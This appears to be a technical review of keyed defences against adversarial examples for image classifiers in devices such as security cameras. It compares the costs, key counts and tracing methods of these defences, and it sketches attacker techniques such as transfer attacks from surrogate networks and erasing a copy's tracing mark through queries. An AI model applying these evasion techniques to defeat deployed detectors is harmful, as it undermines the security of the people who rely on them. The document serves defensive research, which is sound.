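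Training a separate network for each camera under the shared key would help only partly, because an attacker who has the key and the public training data can train their own network with it. Nobody has measured how well attacks transfer between separately trained networks with the same key. PGD examples transfer well between unkeyed networks that differ only in their random initialisation, and networks that share a key would probably behave the same way.

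After a leak, the vendor can change the key. Shumailov and colleagues list this as an advantage of using keys, and AprilPyone and Kiya note that it requires retraining the network. With individual keys, the vendor has to replace one network, but with a family key, every camera needs the new network, including the attacker's. He can start extracting again as soon as his camera has updated.

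## What do keys cost, and how many different networks can they give?

Almost every keyed defence needs a newly trained network for each key, so a vendor has to pay for another training run whenever it gives a bank its own key or replaces a leaked one. The key may also lower accuracy on ordinary images or increase the computing each camera has to do.

The table compares these costs. The figures for shuffled blocks come from AprilPyone and Kiya, except those for the vision transformer, which come from *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023). An epoch is one pass through the training images.

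| Defence | Network and data | Clean accuracy, unkeyed | Clean accuracy, keyed | Training for each key | Added cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitatapatra | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 91.12% and 93.58% | not reported | Training with the activation penalty, time not reported | 5.40% more operations |
| One shuffle of the whole image | CIFAR-10 | 95.45% | 65.16% | One network | One rearrangement of the pixels |
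| Shuffled 4 × 4 blocks | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.45% | 91.84% | 200 epochs | Negligible, by its designers' account |
| FFX encryption, 4 × 4 blocks | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.45% | 92.30% | 200 epochs | One table lookup for half of the values |
| Shuffled 4 × 4 blocks | ResNet50, ImageNet | 73.70% | 72.41% | 15 epochs from pre-trained weights | Negligible, by its designers' account |
| Shuffled 4 × 4 blocks | Vision transformer, ImageNet | 85.10% | 83.40% | 15 hours on four processors, from pre-trained weights | One rearrangement of the pixels |
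| Nine keyed classifiers, summed | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 92.3% | Nine networks | Nine networks run on each image |
| Fixed trigger | Average of five designs, CIFAR-10 | 94.25% | 92.07% | One network, with every image in two forms | One addition per pixel value |

Sitatapatra's keyed accuracy is missing because Shumailov and colleagues list the same clean accuracies for their keyed networks as for their unkeyed ones. The source and target accuracies are 99.13% and 99.25% on LeNet5, 89.51% and 90.14% on MCifarNet, and 91.12% and 93.58% on ResNet18. Separately trained networks are unlikely to match on all six figures to two decimal places, so the row was probably copied from the unkeyed table.

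A keyed network's accuracy under attack is a rough lower limit on its accuracy without one, since an attack rarely makes a network more accurate. The keyed LeNet5 target still classified 99.22% of one set of DeepFool examples correctly, so its key barely reduced accuracy on handwritten digits. The keyed ResNet18 target's best result under any attack was 77.50%, so its key may have reduced accuracy by up to 16 points.

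Shuffling the whole image lowers accuracy far more than shuffling within blocks, and on ImageNet it reduced accuracy to only 9.99%. When pixels were shuffled within blocks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.45% to 76.22% as the blocks grew from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16. An earlier experiment by AprilPyone and Kiya found a similar fall, from 94.08% to 73.51%. However, Tanaka and colleagues found that larger blocks were better at resisting attacks built on an unkeyed network. FFX encryption lost less accuracy over the same block sizes, falling only from 93.67% to 91.38%.

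The nine summed classifiers are more accurate than the single unkeyed one, probably because of the summing rather than the keys. With three classifiers, the error rate was 9.95%, slightly worse than the 9.5% of one ordinary network. Taran and colleagues point out that the vendor can train the classifiers in parallel and needn't tune each one as carefully as a single network. That may make training easier, but the camera still has to run all nine.

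### What the detector and the guard compute

Sitatapatra was designed to run on cheap hardware, and its paper counts the operations it adds. A layer with C channels, each a grid of H × W positions, outputs CHW activations. For each activation x, the detector can compute the key's polynomial 2x² + 3x + 5 as (2x + 3)x + 5. This takes two operations, each consisting of one multiplication and one addition. Comparing the result with the threshold is a third operation, so the detector needs 3CHW operations for the layer.

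The guard first averages each channel, which takes CHW operations. Multiplying the averages by its C × C matrix takes C², applying the key's constants takes C, and rescaling every activation takes another CHW. Together, the two modules add

$$5CHW + C^2 + C$$

An ordinary convolution with 3 × 3 filters and C channels on both sides takes 9C²HW operations. Dividing the first amount by the second, and dropping one tiny term, gives the overhead:

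$$\frac{5}{9C}+\frac{1}{9HW}$$

The overhead is therefore small when a layer has many channels and a large grid. In ResNet18, it is about 1% for a layer with 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. In the last layers, the grid is a single position, and the guard's matrix alone takes a ninth as much computation as the convolution.

| Network | Original operations | Detector | Guard | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
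| LeNet5 | 480,500 | 28,160 | 7,660 | 7.45% |
| ResNet18 | 37,016,576 | 152,094 | 1,847,106 | 5.40% |
| MCifarNet | 174,301,824 | 715,422 | 646,082 | 0.64% (0.78% from these counts) |

The paper's figure of 0.64% for MCifarNet is too low, because its own counts give 0.78%. The LeNet5 figure is also doubtful, because the detector's count of 28,160 should be a multiple of three but isn't.

The ResNet18 counts, on the other hand, match the formulas exactly when all 20 convolutional layers and the ten class scores are included. Almost two thirds of the added operations are matrix multiplications in the five layers with 512 channels. These multiplications take the same number of operations whatever the size of the image. By the same formulas, the overhead would fall from 5.40% to about 0.8% on photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, so it would probably be lower on a real security camera than the experiment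 suggests. Shumailov and colleagues don't report running times or energy use, which also depend on how often the camera has to move activations in and out of memory.

### Why a stricter key is harder to train

A vendor who wants a more sensitive alarm can choose a key that permits a narrower range of activations, but this makes the network harder to train. Shumailov and colleagues say that the choice of polynomial affects clean accuracy, detection and training time, though they give no figures for accuracy or training time.

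The difficulty may come from the penalty's size at the start of training. Suppose 10,000 of ResNet18's roughly 50,700 activations equal 1 and the rest are zero. Under the strict key, with its limit of 0.281, the polynomial equals 10 at each of those activations, so the penalty is 100,000. A network that guesses among ten classes has a classification loss of only 2.3. Unless the designer gives the penalty a tiny weight, training will push the activations down and do almost nothing to improve classification. Under the loose key, with its limit of 10.92, the same activations add nothing to the penalty, and the network can learn to classify from the first step.

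Another drawback is false alarms, which the researchers kept below 1% of clean images. At a rate of 1%, a camera that classifies one image per second, or 86,400 a day, would raise 864 false alarms daily. Many would come in bursts, because successive images of the same scene are alike, and the vendor could require several alarms in a row before alerting anyone. Even so, a bank would need a far lower rate than the experiments aimed for. The obvious way to lower it is to loosen the key, but that makes detection worse.

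### Adding a key to a network that is already trained

MaungMaung and colleagues call earlier keyed defences impractical on devices, mainly because the models must be trained from scratch. They start instead from a public vision transformer already trained on about 14 million images, and fine-tune it on ImageNet with the pixels shuffled inside each block. The transformer isn't a convolutional network, but fine-tuning should also shorten training for convolutional designs with public weights, as the 15 epochs for ResNet50 suggest.

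They tried two kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 86.57 million of the network's parameters and took about 900 minutes on four A100 data-centre processors. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices with 1.38 million parameters. It took about 1,200 minutes on one A100. LoRA therefore needs about a third of the processor time per key, 20 hours instead of 60, even though it trains less than 2% as many parameters.

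The next table gives each network's accuracy on clean images and under attack with perturbations of 4/255. The attacker fine-tunes the same public network in the same way, but with a guessed key, and uses the resulting network to make the adversarial examples.

| Block size | Full: clean | Full: attacked | LoRA: clean | LoRA: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 83.40% | 81.45% | 81.12% | 51.56% |
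| 8 × 8 | 82.62% | 80.68% | 79.94% | 7.62% |
| 16 × 16 | 82.02% | 79.58% | 79.71% | 0.73% |

Full fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 to 3.1 points, and the attack with a guessed key lowers it by about two more. Attacks built on the public network left all six keyed networks with 78% to 79% accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the attack was AutoAttack, which may be too weak a test of transfer.

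Networks made with LoRA offer almost no protection with larger blocks. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA doesn't let the first layer adapt fully to the key, but they leave the question to later work. A 16 × 16 colour block holds 768 values, and with the setting they used, LoRA can adapt the first layer to only 16 patterns among them. If they are right, training may settle on the coarse patterns that are most useful for recognising objects, which would be the same whatever the key. Networks with different keys would then depend on the same features of the original image, so attacks would transfer easily between them. Attacks on the public network would do less damage because that network can use finer detail.

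### Why the number of keys says little

The LoRA networks had an enormous number of possible keys, but with 16 × 16 blocks a guessed key worked as well as the right one. A vendor needs to know how many networks it can make that resist attacks built on one another, and that number can be far smaller than the number of keys.

A block of n values can be shuffled into n! orders, each a different key, so a 2 × 2 greyscale block has 4! = 24 keys. AprilPyone and Kiya also shuffle values across the three colours, which gives a 2 × 2 block 12! keys, or about 479 million, and a 4 × 4 block 48!, or about 10⁶¹. Bit flipping has far fewer keys because each key only picks which half of the positions to flip. A 2 × 2 colour block has 924, so an attacker could try them all.

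Many of these keys are nearly the same. Suppose the vendor wants no two cameras to send the same pixel of the greyscale block to the same place. The first pixel can go to only four places, so at most four of the 24 keys can meet this condition together. If the pixels are a, b, c and d, one such set is abcd, badc, cdab and dcba, and the first doesn't shuffle anything.

Overlap of this kind matters less in larger blocks, since two random orders of 48 values agree in only one position on average. But even with larger blocks, different keys don't guarantee different networks. Adversarial examples that Tanaka and colleagues made on an unkeyed network fooled a network with shuffled 4 × 4 blocks almost every time. If other keys do no better, the vendor's 10⁶¹ keys give about as much protection against that attacker as a single key would.

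Combining classifiers has a similar problem. Taran and colleagues argue that an attacker has to guess which classifiers the key has selected. A key that selects five of nine classifiers has 126 options, but any two of these share at least one classifier, and many share three or four. An attack that fools one selection will therefore often face many of the same classifiers in another.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that randomly binds each class to a partner class, with a different binding in each buyer's copy. Ten classes allow over a million different bindings. But for an image of a car, the class bound to cars probably matters most, and there are only nine possibilities, so at least two of any ten copies must have the same partner for cars.

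Random seeds are unlimited too, but an attacker doesn't need the victim's seed if his own models have enough in common with the victim's. In the 2025 study *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, the attacker changes ten bytes of a malicious file to get it past the detector. He succeeded 90% of the time with the detector's own model, but only 35% of the time with a model trained from another seed. He could raise his success rate again by training more models and building one attack on all of them.

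### How many activation ranges fit?

Sitatapatra's polynomials can have an unlimited choice of coefficients, but the alarm depends only on which activations they permit. When two keys had similar limits, attacks got past the alarm in one direction between their networks. A better measure of how many different networks the keys can give is how many separate ranges fit into the values a network can use. The following example is not from the paper.

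Suppose that usable activations run from 0 to U, that each key permits one interval of width w, and that the vendor leaves a gap g between the intervals of different keys. The number of keys is

$$m=\left\lfloor\frac{U+g}{w+g}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Let U be 14, close to the highest value that any published key permits, and let the gap be 1. Intervals of width 2 then give five keys, with the ranges 0 to 2, 3 to 5, 6 to 8, 9 to 11 and 12 to 14. Intervals of width 6 are easier to train but give only two keys. Narrowing them to width 1 gives seven, and makes training harder.

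Even five is optimistic, because four of those ranges exclude zero, and a ReLU normally outputs zero for many of its inputs. To keep the network trainable, the vendor could let every key permit 0 to 2 plus one of the other four ranges. The key for 0 to 2 and 6 to 8 is a third-order polynomial:

$$x^3-16x^2+76x \quad\text{with threshold } 96$$

This takes one more operation per activation than the published keys. It leaves four keys with separate upper ranges, and an attack that keeps every activation between 0 and 2 would pass all four detectors. The vendor could get 16 combinations by permitting several upper ranges at once, but many would overlap.

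Shumailov and colleagues suggest a better way to get more keys, which is to use different ones in different parts of the network. If each of ResNet18's 20 convolutional layers has its own choice of four upper ranges, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, combinations. Two random combinations would agree in five layers on average. An activation outside its range in any one layer raises an alarm, so partial agreement may do little harm. But the researchers don't test keys that vary by layer, and these keys would all still share the range from 0 to 2.

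### Which cameras should share a key?

Shumailov and colleagues suggest a completely independent key for the cameras sold to each bank. For mass-market devices, they suggest training perhaps several dozen families with different keys, as some makers of pay-TV smartcards have done to stop attacks from scaling. They consider it impractical to give each unit its own key when units sell for a few dollars.

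The cost of the ImageNet transformers supports this advice. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, full fine-tuning costs $120 per key. A bank could easily afford that for its security system, and 36 families would cost $4,320. Giving each of a million cameras its own key would cost $120 million, but the cameras would bring in only a few million dollars if they sold for a few dollars each. A small convolutional network would be cheaper to train, but the vendor would still have to test and keep track of a million different networks.

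Families limit how far an attack spreads, but they don't stop an attacker who is willing to buy several cameras. With 36 equally large families, an attacker who has learned to fool one family can fool about 3% of the cameras in use. If cameras cost $30 each and he can tell which family each belongs to, he can buy one from every family for $1,080 and learn to fool them all. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar objection to Abdelnabi and Fritz's plan to switch at random between a few networks. They argue that the chance of the attacker and victim getting the same network is still too high.

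Training the families to resist one another, as Abdelnabi and Fritz did, takes rapidly more work as networks are added, because the training must cover every pair. There are 15 pairs among six networks but 630 among 36. Zhang and colleagues note that the published experiments with this kind of training produced only two and six networks. Their own attractors avoid the problem because each copy needs only a new seed and no training. Their tests also showed that when several buyers pool their copies, the protection weakens gradually as more buyers join.

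In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019), each device trains its own networks. When idle, it randomly alters the weights of the factory's network and retrains from there, which can be up to four times faster than training from scratch. It makes several networks this way, takes a majority vote, and treats strong disagreement among them as a sign of an attack. The new weights are the secret, so an attacker who copies the factory's network doesn't have them.

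C&W examples built on the factory's network still fooled a single new network 7% to 17% of the time. Running several networks multiplies the computing for each image. Song and colleagues cut the time by up to a factor of five by running the networks one after another and stopping once the answer was clear enough, but they measured this on a small computer with a graphics processor, which a camera sold for a few dollars wouldn't have.

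A vendor who replaces a key usually has to send out a retrained network with it. At four bytes per parameter, a new version of the ImageNet transformer is about 346 megabytes. The LoRA version would need only 5.5 megabytes if the camera kept the shared weights, but an attack using a guessed key defeated the LoRA networks. With Sitatapatra, the vendor could fine-tune the existing network to a nearby key more quickly than training a new one. That would be a poor choice after a leak, because attacks can transfer between networks whose keys are too similar.

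## Can an adversarial example be traced to the device it was built on?

Changing a leaked key only helps if the vendor knows which key leaked. Pay-TV broadcasters can solve a similar problem by giving each subscriber's decoder different keys. If a subscriber copies his keys into pirate decoders, the broadcaster can buy one, read out the keys and look up whose they were. Cryptographers call this traitor tracing. While studying which activations set off the alarm, Shumailov and colleagues discovered by accident that they could often trace an adversarial example to the keyed network it came from.

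If the bank's camera saves the image used to attack it, the vendor could work out which key the attacker's own camera holds. The vendor could then replace that key, stop sending updates to that camera, or look up who bought it. When a family of cameras shares a key, the vendor can identify only the family. With 36 families, about 3% of the customers would still be suspects.

### Sitatapatra's test with four keys

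Shumailov and colleagues trained networks with the four published keys and generated adversarial examples on each. They then trained a support vector machine (SVM) on 5,000 of these images to recognise the source network, and tested it on 10,000 others. They did this once with only FGSM examples and once with a mixture of FGSM, DeepFool and C&W examples.

They report precision, recall and F1 for each key. Suppose that 25 of 100 images came from camera A, and that the SVM attributes 20 images to A, 15 of them correctly. Precision is the share of those attributions that are right, 15/20 or 0.75. Recall is the share of A's images that the SVM found, 15/25 or 0.60. F1 combines the two:

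$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot 0.75\cdot 0.60}{0.75+0.60}=0.67$$

| Activations the key permits | FGSM: precision | FGSM: recall | FGSM: F1 | Three attacks: precision | Three attacks: recall | Three attacks: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 7.68 to 14.32 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 0 to 0.281 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
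| 0 to 0.225 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| All keys (micro F1) | | | 0.72 | | | 0.40 |

The micro F1 score pools the counts for all four keys. Each image has one true source and is attributed to one key, so the score equals the share of images attributed correctly. Random guessing among four equally frequent keys would score 0.25 on average.

With FGSM, the SVM separated the two distinct keys well but could hardly tell the two similar ones apart. Assuming each key supplied a quarter of the test images, which fits the averages, when the SVM had narrowed the source down to the similar pair, it picked the right key only 54% to 60% of the time. A vendor who replaces a leaked key with a similar one might therefore be unable to tell later attacks on the new network from those on the old one.

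With three attacks, the results are worse than the paper's summary suggests. Shumailov and colleagues write that precision for the distinct keys falls to 81% and 85%, but recall falls to 29% and 28%, so the SVM missed more than two thirds of the images from those networks. The same arithmetic implies that it attributed about 5,750 of the 10,000 images to the key that permits 0 to 0.225. Precision for that key is 30%, barely better than the 25% the SVM would get by attributing every image to it.

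### Marks that an attack leaves without a key

Each attack method may leave its own pattern, which can hide the source network's, and this may partly explain the drop. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) shows that one can determine which algorithm produced an adversarial example. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) therefore treats the network, the algorithm and the algorithm's settings as separate things to identify.

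The attack algorithm may even be easier to recognise than the network it targets. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) studied attacks on systems that recognise people by their voices. They identified which of eight attacks had produced a recording 86.48% of the time, but they identified which of four networks it targeted 72.28% of the time.

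Adversarial examples can also reveal information about a source network that has no key. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, trained a network to infer the source's filter size, activation function and share of zero weights from adversarial examples. The trained network could also infer these properties from transferred attacks. An investigator might use such a tool to find out that an attack came from a different design than the one in the vendor's cameras.

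Shumailov and colleagues didn't repeat their test with four unkeyed networks trained from different seeds, so the SVM may have recognised other differences between the networks rather than their keys. In that case, the vendor could still usefully trace adversarial examples, but might not need Sitatapatra to do it.

### Copies that ignore different pixels

Later designs deliberately mark each copy. *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) gives every customer's copy a random mask. *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024), a student project in Hong Kong, builds on this method and explains how it works. The mask sets about half of the pixel values to zero before the image enters the network. The masked values can't affect the output, so their gradient is zero and changing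 them doesn't help an attack.

To trace an example, the investigator subtracts the original image, which leaves the perturbation δ. For each copy j, he averages the size of the change over the positions that the copy's mask M hides:

$$s_j=\frac{\sum_p M_{j,p}\,|\delta_p|}{\sum_p M_{j,p}}$$

The copy with the lowest score is the likely source. Suppose an image has four pixels, copy A ignores the second and fourth, and copy B ignores the first and second. An attack on A changes the pixels by 0.03, 0, 0.05 and 0. A's score is 0 and B's is 0.015, so A is the likely source. Cheng and colleagues also have a version that doesn't need the original image.

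With ten copies, Hu and colleagues correctly traced 91.0% to 97.4% of the examples, depending on the data set, network and attack. They counted only examples that also fooled another copy. The method should work with many more copies, because two random masks on a CIFAR-10 image differ in about 1,536 of 3,072 positions. The published code for *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* defaults to 100 copies, and its demonstration uses 50.

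The copies share most of their layers, and the vendor retrains only the early ones for each mask, so training each copy takes little computation. But the masks can reduce accuracy a lot. In Hu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.88% to 89.72% for ResNet18 and from 91.01% to 80.85% for VGG16.

An attacker who knows about the mask could probably erase the mark easily, though Hu and colleagues don't test this. If he can see his copy's scores for each class, he can change one pixel value at a time and note which changes have no effect. This takes about 3,072 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. He can then add random changes at those positions, which can't spoil the attack on his own copy and probably won't weaken it much on others. His copy's score rises to the level of the other copies', so tracing the example is no better than guessing.

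The mark may also be lost outside a computer. Hu and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a road sign, but a camera never captures the sign at exactly the same position and brightness as in the original image. If the recorded perturbation shifts by one pixel, it no longer lines up with the mask.

### Copies with a decoy that attracts the attack

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, put the mark in the class scores instead. Their copies resemble the attractor-based ones of Zhang and colleagues. Each contains the same classifier C and a small extra network T, the tracer, which differs from copy to copy:

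$$M_i(x)=C(x)+\alpha\,T_i(x)$$

Training makes the tracer's output change sharply when the image changes slightly, so an attack can change the tracer's output more easily than the classifier's. The vendor trains one tracer and gives each copy the same outputs in a different order.

For example, suppose α is 0.15 and an attack has moved C's scores to 0.55 for the right class and 0.35 for a wrong one. On the attacker's copy, it has also moved the tracer's outputs for those classes to −0.8 and 0.8. The totals are then 0.43 and 0.47, so the wrong class wins. Another copy's tracer has its outputs in a different order and might give 0.1 and −0.2, making the totals 0.565 and 0.32, so the right class wins. To find the source, the investigator runs the image through every copy and subtracts the tracer's output for the runner-up from its output for that copy's top class. The difference is 1.6 on the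 attacker's copy and 0.3 on the other.

Fang and colleagues tested five copies with attacks that see only the predicted class. At α = 0.15, they traced 90.2% to 98.0% of the examples correctly, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With ten copies, they still traced at least 94.4% in tests on ResNets. Reordering the outputs gives at most 90 sufficiently different copies for a ten-class task, but the vendor can make more by also scrambling each tracer's input.

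When the tracers had random weights and no training, tracing accuracy fell to between 14.9% and 32.6%, compared with 20% for guessing among five copies. Random differences between copies were therefore not enough for this method.

Like attractors, this design depends on hiding the network's internals from the attacker. An attacker who can remove the tracer and attack the shared classifier alone would produce adversarial examples with no mark identifying his copy.

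### Do the attacks that matter leave a trace?

An adversarial example that fools only the attacker's own copy is easy to trace, because the vendor can try it on every copy and see which one it fools. Such an example harms nobody else, so a fairer test of tracing counts only examples that also fool another copy. Fang and colleagues report these separately for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 examples in each row. QEBA is an attack similar to HopSkipJump.

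| Attack | Tracer's weight α | Examples that fooled another copy | Share of those traced correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.05 | 686 | 93.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.10 | 254 | 90.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.15 | 108 | 75.0% |
| QEBA | 0.05 | 308 | 81.8% |
| QEBA | 0.10 | 318 | 90.9% |
| QEBA | 0.15 | 342 | 94.2% |

For HopSkipJump at α = 0.15, the overall tracing accuracy is 97.3%, but 892 of the 1,000 examples fooled only the source device. The method failed to trace a quarter of the 108 that also fooled another device. As the tracer's weight grows, fewer HopSkipJump examples transfer, and those that do are harder to trace, probably because they transfer by changing the shared classifier's output and not the tracer's. QEBA doesn't follow this pattern, so reducing transfer doesn't always make tracing harder.

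They conflict more clearly when an attacker has two cameras. Fang and colleagues attacked two copies in turn until the example fooled both, and tracing accuracy fell from 98.0% to 50.0%. They don't explain whether a correct trace must identify both copies or only one. Accuracy recovered to 97.5% when each copy had its own main classifier, trained so that the classifiers' gradients pointed in different directions. This design gives up the saving from sharing one classifier, and Fang and colleagues tested it against only one attack.

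Hu and colleagues considered two attackers who each build an example and merge the two images, for instance by averaging them. The investigator looks for pixels that neither copy uses, which are about a quarter of the total when the masks are random. With ten copies, and so 45 possible pairs, the method identified the right pair 56% to 85% of the time, averaged over the ways of merging. Accuracy fell with a third attacker and rose when the investigator had several examples from the same group. The method needs the original image and the number of attackers, which an investigator may not know.

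Merging finished examples didn't clearly help the attackers. On CIFAR-10, examples from one attacker fooled about 17% of the other copies with one attack method and 18% with another. Merged examples fooled about 18% with the first method and 12% to 14% with the second. The attacks that combine many surrogates showed that building one perturbation on several networks at once is stronger. A perturbation built this way is also less likely to depend on the mark of any one copy.

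An attack built on an unkeyed surrogate is the hardest case for tracing. All of these methods pick the best match among the known copies, so they would trace the attack to an innocent customer even though it came from none of the vendor's devices. The vendor could require a minimum score before accusing anyone, but if each innocent copy has an independent 3% chance of passing, at least one of 36 will pass in 67% of such attacks. A trace may be good enough for deciding which key to replace, but it is weak evidence for accusing a buyer.

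### What should a device do when the alarm goes off?

Although the device has to react at once, tracing can wait until after an attack, provided the device keeps the image. *NeuroTrace* (2026) detects adversarial examples from a record of the network's internal computation. It likewise recommends such recording mainly for offline auditing, forensic analysis and incident response, because the recording slows the system down.

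Anderson and Shumailov argue in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* that the designer should plan this reaction for the whole system. When the alarm goes off, the system switches to a more cautious mode. A bank's camera could call a guard or rely on a door sensor. A self-driving car could sound an alarm and come safely to a stop, and some countries already require autonomous vehicles to have a safety system that does this without changing lane. They admit that stopping safely is harder than it looks, since cars often lose track of their lane at road works.

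False alarms limit how drastic the response can be. A car with a 1% false alarm rate can't stop at every alarm, so it might slow down slightly at first and stop only if the alarms continue.

Attackers can also exploit a cautious response by flooding an area with adversarial images to force machines into their restricted mode. Anderson and Shumailov call this stress jamming. If cars stop whenever they see such an image, an attacker could block a city's traffic.

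Different keys don't prevent this and may make it easier, because the attacker no longer has to fool the target. On ResNet18, Sitatapatra's alarm went off for most large perturbations built on a network with another key. The vendor would have a better chance of tracing such an attack, because Shumailov and colleagues found that large, coarse perturbations were the easiest to attribute. Until the vendor traces the attack, the cars have to treat each alarm as possibly real.
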